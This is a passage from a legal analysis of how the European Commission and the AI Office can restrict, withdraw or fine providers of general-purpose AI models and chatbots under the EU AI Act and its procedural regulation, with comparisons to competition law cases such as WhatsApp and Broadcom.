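Providers have procedural rights before the Commission requests a measure, and most of them come from a product safety law. *Article 94*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, applies Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation to model providers "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). Article 18 was written for national authorities that inspect goods such as toys and machinery.

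Article 93 does not specify what a request must contain. Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) fills this gap. Under it, an authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, communicate the measure without delay, and tell the company how and by when it can challenge it. A letter calling a model "unsafe" would therefore have to explain why.

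The authority must also give the company at least ten working days to be heard before taking the measure. If the Commission notified a provider on Monday 7 December 2026 that it planned to request a withdrawal, the minimum period would run from the next day to Monday 21 December, and the model could stay on the market during that time.

The Commission can request a measure without first hearing the provider if urgency makes a prior hearing impossible. The urgency must relate to health, safety or another public interest that the relevant law protects. The Commission must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* likewise describes the right to a prior hearing as applying "except in an emergency".

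The exception is easiest to justify when people are already being harmed or an attack could happen within days. It would be harder to justify if the Commission had known about the danger for two months. In intermediate cases, the Commission could give the provider a day or two to respond. Article 18 does not mention shorter hearings, but if the Commission may act without any prior hearing, a short one should also be lawful, and it would be easier to defend in court than no hearing.

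Even with the full ten days to respond, a provider facing a planned withdrawal may know only the Commission's stated grounds and not all the evidence behind them. The procedural regulation gives access to the Commission's file only after the Commission has sent preliminary findings, which it must do before a fine but not before an Article 93 measure. The provider could argue that the hearing is inadequate without access to the file, especially if the decisive evidence is a test that it cannot reproduce.

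### Fines for refusing

If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €30 million could in theory have to pay half its turnover, although the fine must be proportionate.

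The ceiling on fines in Article 101, 3 percent of turnover, applies to all four grounds. It is lower than the ceilings in the DSA (6 percent) and the EU's data protection law (4 percent). Christoph gives a separate ceiling of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that withhold information or access, but Article 101 contains no such distinction.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The procedural regulation gives the provider at least 21 days. The March 2026 draft set a minimum of 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The response can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes that only contain evidence, and the Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives late.

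Disputes about documents can prolong this stage. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. Generally, only its outside lawyers and technical experts may see the rest of the file, under terms the Commission sets, and they have one week to ask for more of it to be disclosed. If the Commission wants to disclose something that another company considers confidential, that company has a week to object. If it objects, the Commission must wait at least one more week after its decision before disclosing the information.

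When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A provider cannot rely on time limits to avoid a fine. The Commission has five years to impose one, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. This period restarts whenever the Commission takes an investigative step, such as requesting information or inviting the provider to a structured dialogue, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine.

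### No daily penalties

Many regulators can also impose periodic penalty payments, which are useful in a crisis because the amount owed typically grows with each day that a company fails to comply. The AI Act's rules for model providers mention such payments but do not appear to authorise them.

Article 101 allows the Commission to impose fines, but refers to "the fine or periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount. The procedural regulation mentions periodic penalty payments only in its rules on limitation periods. Neither text empowers the Commission to impose them or sets a daily rate. The procedural regulation could not have created the power, because Article 101 only allows it to set procedures for decisions on fines. The references are probably left over from other EU laws, such as the DSA, that do provide for these payments.

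The Commission can still set a higher fine for a longer refusal. It might also be able to fine a provider again if the refusal continues, but it would first have to send new preliminary findings and wait at least another 21 days.

### The ordinary and the shortest sequence

In an ordinary case, the Commission would go through most of the steps below. In an emergency, it could leave out nearly everything before the request:

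| Step | Ordinary sequence | Shortest sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks with the provider | Technical compliance dialogue, then perhaps a structured dialogue | None |
| Evidence | Information request, consultation of the AI Board and evaluation | Evidence that the Commission already has |
| Hearing | At least 10 working days before the request | As soon as possible after the request |
| Request | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
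| Deadline to comply | Set by the Commission | Set by the Commission, possibly within hours |
| If the provider refuses | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to respond, then a possible fine | The same |

The two fixed periods in the ordinary sequence add up to about five weeks, but gathering the evidence would probably take months. The shortest sequence has no waiting period before the request, so the Commission would mainly need time to set out its grounds and approve the text. It could plausibly do this in a day or two if the evidence was clear. But if the provider refused, the Commission would have to wait at least three weeks before imposing a fine, and the model could remain on the market in the meantime.

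## Interim measures against a model in urgent cases

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, which gives a provider some room to argue that it may refuse. Article 5(3) of the Commission's procedural regulation is more forceful because it lets the Commission "order" interim measures against the provider of a general-purpose model before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine. An interim measure is a temporary order that an authority makes before it has finally established an infringement, usually to prevent harm while it investigates. The only example in Article 5(3) is preventing a model from being made available on the market.

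The power dates from 10 August 2026, when the regulation entered into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can use it if:

- the matter is urgent
- the urgency comes from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers
- the evidence supports a prima facie finding of an infringement of the Act
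- it acts by decision

The infringement condition is the most restrictive, because a model can be dangerous even if its provider has followed every rule. The Commission's authority to give itself this power is also doubtful.

### Urgency and serious damage

The procedural regulation does not define urgency. When EU courts decide whether to grant interim relief, they ask whether serious harm is likely before the case ends, and the same test fits here. If testers found that a newly released model gave working instructions for making a nerve agent, and an evaluation would take two months, the case would clearly be urgent. It would be much less urgent if the provider had already switched the model off and agreed to keep it off until the evaluation was over.

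The damage condition is oddly worded because it refers to serious damage to "safety requirements, or other grounds relating to the public interest", and a ground cannot be damaged. The drafters seem to have merged two older texts. EU competition law allows interim measures in cases of "urgency due to the risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition". The market surveillance regulation lets an authority skip a prior hearing if the urgency is based on health, safety or other public interests. The sensible reading is that the damage must be to health, safety or another public interest.

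Article 1 of the AI Act lists several protected interests, including fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. A model that produced convincing fake recordings of candidates in the week before an election could therefore justify interim measures. The damage does not have to be irreparable or to have happened already. The measures can also apply to models outside the systemic-risk class, and the Commission does not have to evaluate the model or consult the AI Board first.

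CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, wanted to require the Commission to have evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. This would have made the clause harder to misuse, but it might have excluded some cases where speed matters most. Suppose a provider sells access to a dangerous model through an API and announces that it will publish the weights next week. The first attack using a downloaded copy might be a year away, so the risk is hardly immediate, but the Commission has only a week to act.

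### A prima facie infringement

A prima facie finding is a first assessment that the evidence points to an infringement. The Commission needs less evidence for it than for a fine. In *La Cinq*, a 1992 competition case, the EU's lower court held that the Commission does not need the same certainty for interim measures as for a final decision. Under the AI Act, an incident report would probably be enough for a prima facie finding if it indicated that a provider had released a model with systemic risk without testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons. This would be so even if the provider later produced a test that it had forgotten to report.

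Article 5(3) does not expressly require the infringement to be related to the danger. Read literally, it would allow the Commission to block a model that is dangerous because it can be used in cyberattacks on the ground that its provider had not published a summary of its training data. A court would probably consider this disproportionate. It might accept an indirect connection, for instance if the provider had failed to document the model's capabilities and the companies building on it therefore did not know what to guard against.

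### Dangerous models whose providers have broken no rule

Suppose a company releases a model trained with too little compute to be presumed to pose systemic risk, and complies with its documentation duties. A month later, researchers discover that the model is unusually good at disabling water treatment plants. The danger may be urgent and serious, but the Commission cannot order interim measures, because the safety duties in Article 55 do not apply to the model and the provider has therefore infringed nothing.

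The Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk, and Article 55 would then apply. If the provider kept supplying the model without addressing a danger it knew of, the Commission would soon have the prima facie infringement it needs for interim measures. But the Commission would first have to complete the designation, and the provider would then need at least some time to comply. Interim measures could also be unavailable against an older model, because its provider may have until August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from much of Article 53, so their providers have fewer obligations that they could breach.

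Even a provider subject to Article 55 may have a dangerous model without having committed an infringement, because no mitigation is perfect. If the provider tested its model thoroughly and users then found an unanticipated way around the safeguards, the discovery alone would not show an infringement. The case against the provider would become stronger the longer it took to fix the flaw.

The infringement condition makes sense if interim measures exist only to protect the effect of a later decision against the provider, but less so if they are meant to protect the public. The condition makes the Commission's emergency power over models narrower than its ordinary one, since a request to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93 probably does not require an infringement. If a model is dangerous but its provider has broken no rule, the Commission would have to use Article 93 and rely on the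 exception that allows it to hear the provider afterwards. If the courts decided that Article 93 also required an infringement, the Commission could use neither power against such a model.

### Adoption by decision

An interim order would be a decision, and therefore binding on the provider. The Commission must state its reasons, and the order takes effect when the provider is notified. Formally, the college of 27 commissioners takes decisions, but it can approve a text in writing or authorise one commissioner to act, so the Commission can issue an urgent order without waiting for the next weekly meeting.

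The provider has two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. As with a request under Article 93, only the court can suspend the order in the meantime, but it can do so quickly. In July 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, a pharmaceutical sales data company, to license its database structure to competitors. The president of the court provisionally suspended the order within six weeks.

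The Commission can order interim measures only "against a provider", so it cannot use them, or a request under Article 93, to make a cloud company cut off access. The word "including" introduces the market ban, so milder measures also seem possible, such as switching off one capability or limiting access to verified customers.

### Duration and the right to be heard

Article 5(3) does not limit how long an interim measure may last, whereas competition law and the DSA both require the Commission to set a period, which it can renew. The procedural regulation also does not require the Commission to open proceedings after ordering a measure, so an interim order could in theory continue with no prospect of a final decision.

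The principle of proportionality would give providers some protection. A provider that had fixed the problem could ask the Commission to lift the order, and go to court if the Commission refused. The Commission would still be wise to set an end date from the start, because a court is more likely to accept a 30-day ban with a review than an open-ended one.

CCIA Europe objected that the clause does not give providers a right to be heard. It asked the Commission to delete the clause or at least add the hearing rights in Article 18(3) of the market surveillance regulation. The Commission did neither, but the omission has limited effect. Article 94 of the AI Act already applies Article 18 to model providers, and an implementing regulation cannot remove a right in the Act. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives everyone the right to be heard before an individual measure that would adversely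 affect them is taken.

The usual ten working days and the exception for urgent cases would therefore apply to interim measures too. Urgency is already a condition for these measures, but it would not always justify the Commission skipping the hearing, since a matter can be too urgent for a two-month evaluation and still leave time for a short hearing.

### Orders after proceedings have opened

Under the draft implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures only "before opening proceedings". The Future of Life Institute supported the power but objected to this limit. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) calls the limit "an arbitrary constraint" that could leave the public exposed to harm, because investigations of complex models are likely to take a long time.

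The objection is convincing because proceedings against a provider might last a year, and the worst evidence could emerge in month six. The Commission would know far more about the model by then than at the start, but on the wording of Article 5(3) it could no longer order interim measures. It would have to request a restriction or withdrawal under Article 93 instead. The limit might also encourage the Commission to delay opening proceedings to keep the emergency power available.

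It is less clear whether a measure already in force continues once proceedings open. Article 5(3) restricts when the Commission may order a measure but contains no rule on when one lapses, so the better view is that it continues. It would be strange for a ban to end because the Commission had opened proceedings, since that step shows it is taking the case more seriously.

Uuk also wanted the Commission to confirm that interim measures can apply to models already on the market. The request was reasonable because "preventing" a model from being made available could suggest stopping only a future release. But "making available" includes continuing supply, so the Commission can probably stop further supply of a model already on sale. It is more doubtful whether the Commission can also order the provider to disable copies that customers already have.

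### The penalty for disobeying

The procedural regulation does not set a penalty for ignoring an interim measure, and the AI Act does not clearly provide one. In the European Commission's text, Article 101 of the Act allows fines for failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", but interim measures are ordered under Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation. Article 101 also allows fines for infringements of "this Regulation", which means the AI Act, not the rules that implement it.

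The Commission could cite *Recital 169*, which, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, supports fines for failing to comply with measures that the Commission requests "in accordance with this Regulation". That wording is broader than a reference to Article 93. But a recital cannot create a ground for a fine, and courts tend to interpret penalties narrowly.

A safer option would be to fine the provider for the infringement that justified the interim measure. The Commission would then have to prove that infringement fully, and if there turned out to be none, the provider might have defied a binding order without consequence. Uuk also notes the lack of rules on periodic penalty payments and argues that one-off fines may not be enough to make providers comply promptly.

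The Commission could probably avoid most of this problem by using both powers in the same decision. It could use Article 5(3) to order the provider to stop supplying the model and Article 93 to request the same thing. The order would remove any doubt about whether the provider had to comply, and the request would give the Commission an express ground for a fine. Imposing the fine would still take at least as long as under Article 93 alone.

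### From the draft to the final text

The clause appeared in the draft that the Commission published on 12 March 2026 for consultation until 9 April. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that the draft carried a disclaimer saying it contained only the preliminary views of the Commission's services. PPC Land added that banning a model could disrupt advertising campaigns that depended on tools built with it.

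The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, apparently without changing the clause. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* gives the same conditions as the final text, in almost the same words. The Commission did revise other parts of the draft to give providers more time to answer preliminary findings, let them comment on the experts who evaluate their models, and require those experts to declare their interests.

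The published feedback on the interim measures themselves was sharply divided:

| Respondent | View of the clause | Requested change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCIA Europe | Goes beyond the AI Act and lacks a right to be heard | Delete it, or add hearing rights and a "direct and immediate" risk |
| Uuk | Indispensable for acting quickly against serious risks | Cover models already on the market and allow measures after proceedings open |

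CCIA Europe also argued that an order against one model could affect a wide range of applications built on it, and might be technically unworkable for open-source models. By contrast, Uuk argued that being able to stop a model early is more important if many products depend on it, because a failure can spread through all of them quickly.

Other respondents focused on other parts of the draft. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, did not comment on interim measures but asked for oral hearings and an independent hearing officer when the Commission is considering a fine. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) welcomed the draft as a well-structured procedural framework.

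### Could the Commission create this power?

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act. The Commission adopted the procedural regulation under powers that the Act gave it. Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to grant such powers where it needs uniform conditions for its implementation. The resulting "implementing act" can add detail, but the Court of Justice held in a 2014 judgment on EURES, the EU's job-search network, that it may not supplement or amend the law it implements, even on non-essential points. Article 5(3) is therefore invalid if it creates a power that the AI Act does not contain.

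The procedural regulation relies on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act. In the European Commission's text, Article 92(6) covers the arrangements and conditions for evaluating models, so it is hard to see how it could support a ban, especially one that does not require an evaluation. Article 101(6) covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. It is a better basis for interim measures, but taking a provider's model off the market is not a safeguard for the provider, and interim measures are available only before those proceedings open.

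This argument comes from the text alone. CCIA Europe has published a more general objection, that the AI Act and the market surveillance regulation grant powers of this kind only over AI systems, so an implementing act cannot extend them to models. This overstates the limits of the AI Act, because Article 93 applies to models and includes withdrawal. CCIA Europe would have a stronger argument if it said that the Act contains no power to order such a measure on an interim basis.

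Another argument from the text comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems on 8 July 2026, less than two weeks before the Commission adopted the procedural regulation. The legislators put the main powers, hearing rights, fines and periodic penalty payments in the AI Act itself, and left the Commission to settle matters such as access to the file and the details of limitation periods. If they thought those powers important enough to need legislation, a power to take a model off the market would seem to need it too.

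The best reply is that Article 5(3) creates no new power and only sets out how Article 93 is used in urgent cases. Neither CCIA Europe nor Uuk makes this argument, but the text provides some support for it. Article 5(2) of the procedural regulation lets the Commission use Article 93 before opening proceedings. The European Commission's text of Article 93 already allows it to request the most drastic measure mentioned in Article 5(3), keeping a model off the market. Article 5(3) also adds conditions, such as urgency and a prima facie infringement, which limit the Commission more than Article 93 does.

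One weakness of this reply is that Article 5(3) does not mention Article 93, and Article 93 does not authorise the Commission to adopt implementing acts. The reply also works only for measures that Article 93 would allow. If the Commission ordered a provider to add a filter as an interim measure without evaluating the model, it would bypass the evaluation that Article 93 requires before a request for mitigation. An interim ban is therefore easier to defend legally than an order to make the model safer, even though the order would interfere less with the provider's business.

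The Commission could also rely on *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case in which the Court of Justice held that it could order interim measures even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end infringements might otherwise have become ineffective or even illusory. The Commission could argue that its powers over models imply a similar power, and that Article 5(3) merely makes explicit what the Act already contains. A provider would answer that the Commission could order companies to end infringements under the old competition rules, whereas the AI Act only lets it request measures from model providers and fine them. The Court in *Camera Care* also required a risk of serious and irreparable damage, and respect for the company's procedural rights.

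Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation would probably survive a legal challenge if the Commission used it as an urgent version of Article 93 of the AI Act, for a short ban based on strong evidence. It would be much more vulnerable if the Commission used it for measures that Article 93 does not allow. The deadline for a direct challenge to the regulation passed in October 2026, but a provider that received an order could still argue in its own case that Article 5(3) was invalid. A committee of national representatives approved the regulation, but that approval would not protect Article 5(3), since the committee cannot expand the AI Act.

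### The WhatsApp case

Competition law offers the best evidence of how quickly the Commission orders interim measures. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for WhatsApp that barred AI companies from using its business tools to offer general-purpose assistants in the app. Assistants such as ChatGPT would have to leave, while Meta's own assistant could stay. The Commission opened an antitrust case on 4 December, and the terms took full effect on 15 January 2026. On 9 February the Commission sent Meta its objections and announced that it intended to order interim measures. It ordered them on 9 June, about six months after opening the case and almost five months after the terms took full effect.

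The Commission moved somewhat faster in 2019, when it took just under four months to order interim measures against Broadcom, a chipmaker it suspected of pressuring customers to buy from no other supplier. This was its first such order since 2001, when it issued one against IMS Health, so it has had little practice with interim measures even in competition law, which it has enforced for decades.

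The legal tests are similar because the drafters of Article 5(3) evidently borrowed from competition law, but there are important differences:

| | Article 5(3) | Competition law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest | Risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition |
| Infringement | Prima facie finding | Prima facie finding |
| Proceedings | Must not have opened yet | May already be open |
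| Duration | Not specified | Fixed period, renewable |
| Required consultation | None | Committee of national competition authorities |
| Fine for disobeying | No express ground | Up to 10 percent of annual turnover |
| Periodic penalty payments | No express power | Up to 5 percent of average daily turnover |

The harm test is easier to meet under the procedural regulation than it was in the WhatsApp case. There, the Commission had to show that waiting for a final decision could irreparably damage competition, for example because smaller AI companies would lose their users and never recover. For a dangerous model, it would not have to show that the damage was irreparable, though some damage, such as deaths, clearly would be.

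The Commission could also save time on procedure. It ordered the measures against Meta four months after sending its objections, and during that time Meta could respond and the Commission had to consult national authorities. Under Article 5(3), the Commission would not have to consult anyone, and in the most urgent cases it could hear the provider after issuing the order. If it already had convincing evidence, it could plausibly issue an order within days. The shortest route under Article 93 is at least as fast and also allows a hearing afterwards, so the main advantage of Article 5(3) is that the order is clearly binding.

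Evidence is likely to be harder to obtain than in the WhatsApp case, where Meta had published its new terms and the Commission could concentrate on their effects. With an AI model, the Commission may have to run tests for weeks to establish what the model can do, and then investigate what the provider knew and which safety measures it took. If the provider disputed both the danger and the infringement, an interim order could easily take months as well.

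## The AI Office's powers over a developer's own applications

Article 93 and interim measures apply to models, but the Commission can also act against an application alone, such as ChatGPT. It does this through the AI Office, which has had exclusive control over many such applications since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The Office has stronger tools against applications than against models, including inspections and daily penalties. Its main difficulty is finding a breach, because few of the Act's rules for applications currently apply to chatbots.

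### Which applications the Office supervises

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75* makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" where the same provider, or providers in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system. The Office is also exclusively competent for AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine.

The same-company rule has four exceptions:

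- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices
- systems used in critical infrastructure
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, insofar as they fall under Article 74(6)
- systems used in the administration of justice

None of these exceptions applies to AI in the largest platforms and search engines. Four examples show how the rules divide the work:

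| Application | Who supervises its provider | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | AI Office | OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot |
| An assistant inside a large social network, such as Grok on X | AI Office | It is part of a designated platform, whoever made the model |
| A bank's credit-scoring tool on a licensed model | National authority | The bank and the model's developer are separate companies |
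| A medical device running on its manufacturer's own model | National authority | Medical devices are an exception |

The supervisor depends on who built the model and the application, and on what the application does. If the bank bought ChatGPT for its staff, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI as the provider and a national authority would supervise the bank as the deployer. If the bank trained its own general-purpose model, the national authority would still supervise the credit-scoring tool, because Article 74(6) covers high-risk systems in financial services. The AI Office would probably supervise a customer-service chatbot built on the same model.

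The exception for police and border authorities also refers to Article 74(6), which looks like a drafting mistake, since that paragraph is about finance. A court would probably still leave these authorities under national supervision. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus that responsibility should remain national where a specialised supervisor exists.

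Some member states raised concerns about the word "undertaking" during the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member states' views, shows that Czechia and Italy wanted a clearer definition. Poland worried that developers would put the model and the application into separate companies to avoid the Office's powers. EU competition law uses the word for a single economic unit, which can include several companies, so a wholly owned subsidiary should count as part of the same undertaking. It is less clear whether a start-up would count if the model's developer owned 30 percent of it.

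### Investigations and inspections

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Articles 75a to 75d to the Act. Article 75a gives the Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority, including those in Articles 14(4) and 16(3) of the European Union's market surveillance regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019).

The Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance" to open an investigation. It opens one by decision and must then notify the company. It can also use its powers before it opens an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint. At that stage it can carry out unannounced inspections and buy samples under a cover identity, which answers Austria's objection that both are hard to reconcile with notifying the company.

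The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request, which the company may ignore, or by a decision that obliges the company to reply. It can also order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data. In an emergency, the order to preserve data could be the most urgent, since logs that show how a failure began may be gone a month later.

During an inspection, officials may enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy its records, seal rooms, ask staff for explanations, and record the answers. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

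These powers could indirectly help with a case against a model. The Act gives the Office no direct power to question a developer's staff when it investigates a model, but it can question them when it inspects the developer's chatbot. Article 75a lets the Office use what it learns only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the Act's rules on models. The Office would still need a genuine suspicion about the chatbot, because a court could annul an inspection that was a pretext. With a US developer, the bigger limitation is that the engineers may all work in California, where EU officials cannot carry out inspections.

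### Ordering an application off the market

Under Article 16(3) of the market surveillance regulation, the Office can require the company to fix the system, meet conditions before supplying it, warn users, withdraw or recall it, or make it inoperable. If the company does not act, or the problem persists, Article 14(4) lets the Office prohibit or restrict the system's supply, or order the company to withdraw or recall it.

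The Office can probably require a withdrawal without first sending the company preliminary findings, as it would under the slower procedure in Article 75c. Under that procedure, the Office then adopts a decision that establishes the breach and orders measures within a reasonable period. The preamble names the corrective actions in Article 16(3) as a power that the Office may rely on. A company facing an urgent withdrawal might still argue that the Office has to follow Article 75c. The preamble gives this argument some support, because it also forbids the Office from using a general power to get around limits that the new articles place on a related one.

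The company has the same right to be heard as a model provider, with the same exception for urgent cases. It may also have to respond without seeing the Office's file, because access to the file is tied to the slower procedure.

Articles 75a to 75d do not provide for interim measures, but an urgent corrective action can take a chatbot off the market just as fast. It requires more evidence, however. Article 16 provides for corrective action once an authority has found that a product breaks the rules or is liable to endanger its users' health or safety, while an interim measure against a model needs only a prima facie case. If the Office had worrying reports about a chatbot but had not yet tested it, a finding would be harder to defend than a prima facie case.

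The Office can also impose requirements on companies other than the provider, which it cannot do under Article 93. If nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, it can require the removal of online content that refers to the product, or a warning to users. If this is not done, it can require internet companies to restrict access to the website or app.

### Commitments and penalties

A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding under Article 75b. Breaking a binding commitment is an express ground for a fine, unlike breaking a commitment about a model. The Office can also reopen the case if the facts change materially or the company supplied misleading information.

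Fines follow the general scale in Article 99 of the Act. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for violating the new ban on sexual deepfakes, and €15 million or 3 percent for failing to mark AI-generated content. In both cases the higher amount applies. A developer that ignores a corrective action can also be fined up to the lower maximum, but the Office must first send preliminary findings.

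Daily penalties are more useful than fines in a crisis. Under Article 75c, the Office can impose them to make a company carry out a corrective action, submit to an inspection or keep a commitment. The Office must send preliminary findings before it adopts a decision establishing a breach, but the article does not extend this requirement to daily penalties, so they could start much sooner than a fine.

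The cap on these penalties is badly worded. For each day of delay, Article 75c allows a penalty of up to 5 percent of either average daily income or worldwide annual turnover. Read literally, this might allow 5 percent of a year's turnover every day, which cannot be the intention. If the cap is 5 percent of average daily turnover, a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion would pay at most €5 million a day. A very profitable chatbot might earn that much in a day, but the company would also face a fine and bad publicity.

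### Notice to national authorities

Before the Office restricts, withdraws or recalls a system on a national market, it must notify that country's market surveillance authority "without undue delay". For an EU-wide withdrawal, it must notify the authorities in all 27 member states. These authorities have no veto, and Article 75 sets no waiting period, so the Office could notify them and issue its order on the same day. The Office must also consult national authorities "where appropriate", which leaves it a lot of discretion in an emergency.

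National authorities can also ask the Office to act. Under Article 75(2a), an authority must have "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach. It sends its request through its country's single point of contact, names the company, and describes the facts and the rules it believes the company has broken. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months.

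The Office must reply to a national authority's request without undue delay and within four months at most, but the reply only has to state whether the Office intends to use its powers, or why it does not. If the Dutch authority sent a request on 7 December 2026, it might not learn until 7 April 2027 that an investigation was about to begin. By comparison, the Office has two weeks to respond to an alert from the scientific panel about a model. Taking the full four months over an obvious emergency would be unlawful, but an authority that disagreed with the Office about how urgent a case was could do little except repeat its request.

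Article 75a contains a second, looser version of the same right. A national authority that has "reason to suspect" a breach can ask the Office to assess the case, but the article doesn't specify what the request must contain or set a deadline for a reply. An authority with only a few alarming reports could make this request first and send the full one later.

### Which breach could justify pulling a chatbot?

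The Office's task under Article 75 is to enforce the Act's obligations, so it normally needs a breach. In December 2026, the choice is fairly limited:

| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Original bans, including harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
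| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties in listed areas, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI connected with products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The bans are the best grounds for a withdrawal. Grok is an obvious test case for the newest one, which covers nudification tools. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that users had used Grok to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors. A provider breaks this ban if it supplies a system that is intended for such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. One user finding an ingenious way around a good filter would not be enough to show a breach. If a simple prompt worked every time and the provider did nothing about it,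 the Office would have a strong case. It might still have to accept a milder remedy, such as switching off image editing, if that solved the problem.

Transparency breaches are much weaker grounds for withdrawal. A provider whose chatbot doesn't mark its images as AI-generated breaks the law, but withdrawing the chatbot would normally be disproportionate when the provider could add the marks. Withdrawal might be justified if the provider refused to add them and the images were causing serious harm, for example during an election.

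The high-risk duties cover matters such as risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, so they would be the most natural basis for acting against an unsafe application. The Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Even after December 2027, the duties will generally cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly.

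The postponement may make less difference to chatbots than to other applications, though. Austria argued that a general-purpose system cannot be high-risk, because that status depends on a specific intended purpose. An employer that turns a chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants may become the provider of a new high-risk system. Article 75(2) suggests that a general-purpose system can itself be high-risk, since it refers to general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose. But a chatbot for everyday use would probably fall outside the high-risk rules on either view.

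This leaves a gap for some of the worst dangers. A chatbot that gave users working instructions for making a nerve agent would not necessarily break any ban or transparency duty. The Office might rely on the market surveillance regulation, which allows corrective action even against a compliant product if it endangers health or safety. But that provision refers to the safety of users, and most victims of a chemical attack would be other people. The provider could also object that the Office's competence covers only obligations under the AI Act.

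The Office might instead argue that the developer had breached its duty under Article 55 to mitigate the model's systemic risks. But that duty concerns the model, so Article 93 would be the safer basis. Using Article 93 would also be more effective, because withdrawing only the chatbot would leave the same instructions available through other products built on the model. The powers over applications are better suited to dangers that come from the application itself, such as a memory feature that leaks private conversations or an assistant designed to manipulate lonely users.

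### Central control and national independence

The main argument for central control is that a chatbot like ChatGPT is the same product in every member state, so a single order can cover the whole EU. The authority that issues the order also already supervises the underlying model. Central control also helps where national enforcement is missing. In late November 2026, The Brussels Times reports, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban on sexual deepfakes. Such gaps hinder cases against small apps built on someone else's model, but they don't stop the AI Office from acting against Grok on X.

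Germany supported central supervision of AI in the largest platforms and of applications by developers whose models pose systemic risk. It was sceptical about going further, because the supervisor would then depend on who made the model rather than on how risky the application was. The final text has this flaw, so if a recruitment company replaced a licensed model with its own general-purpose model, supervision of its software would move from a national authority to the AI Office, even if the software worked exactly as before. The Netherlands expected the Office to supervise a growing share of applications as such models became easier for small organisations to develop.

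The Dutch also raised probably the most serious objection, which is that national authorities cannot step in if the Office declines a case, even if they suspect a breach. The EU's data protection bodies had a similar concern, according to a summary of their views by the law firm Abreu Advogados, *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Estonia wanted to limit the Office to cross-border cases. Ireland proposed that, for the largest platforms, the Office should act only where the authority in the company's home country had not.

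The legislators met some of these concerns. They left most deployers under national supervision, added exceptions for finance and justice, and gave national authorities the right to a reasoned answer, but did not let those authorities act if the answer is no.

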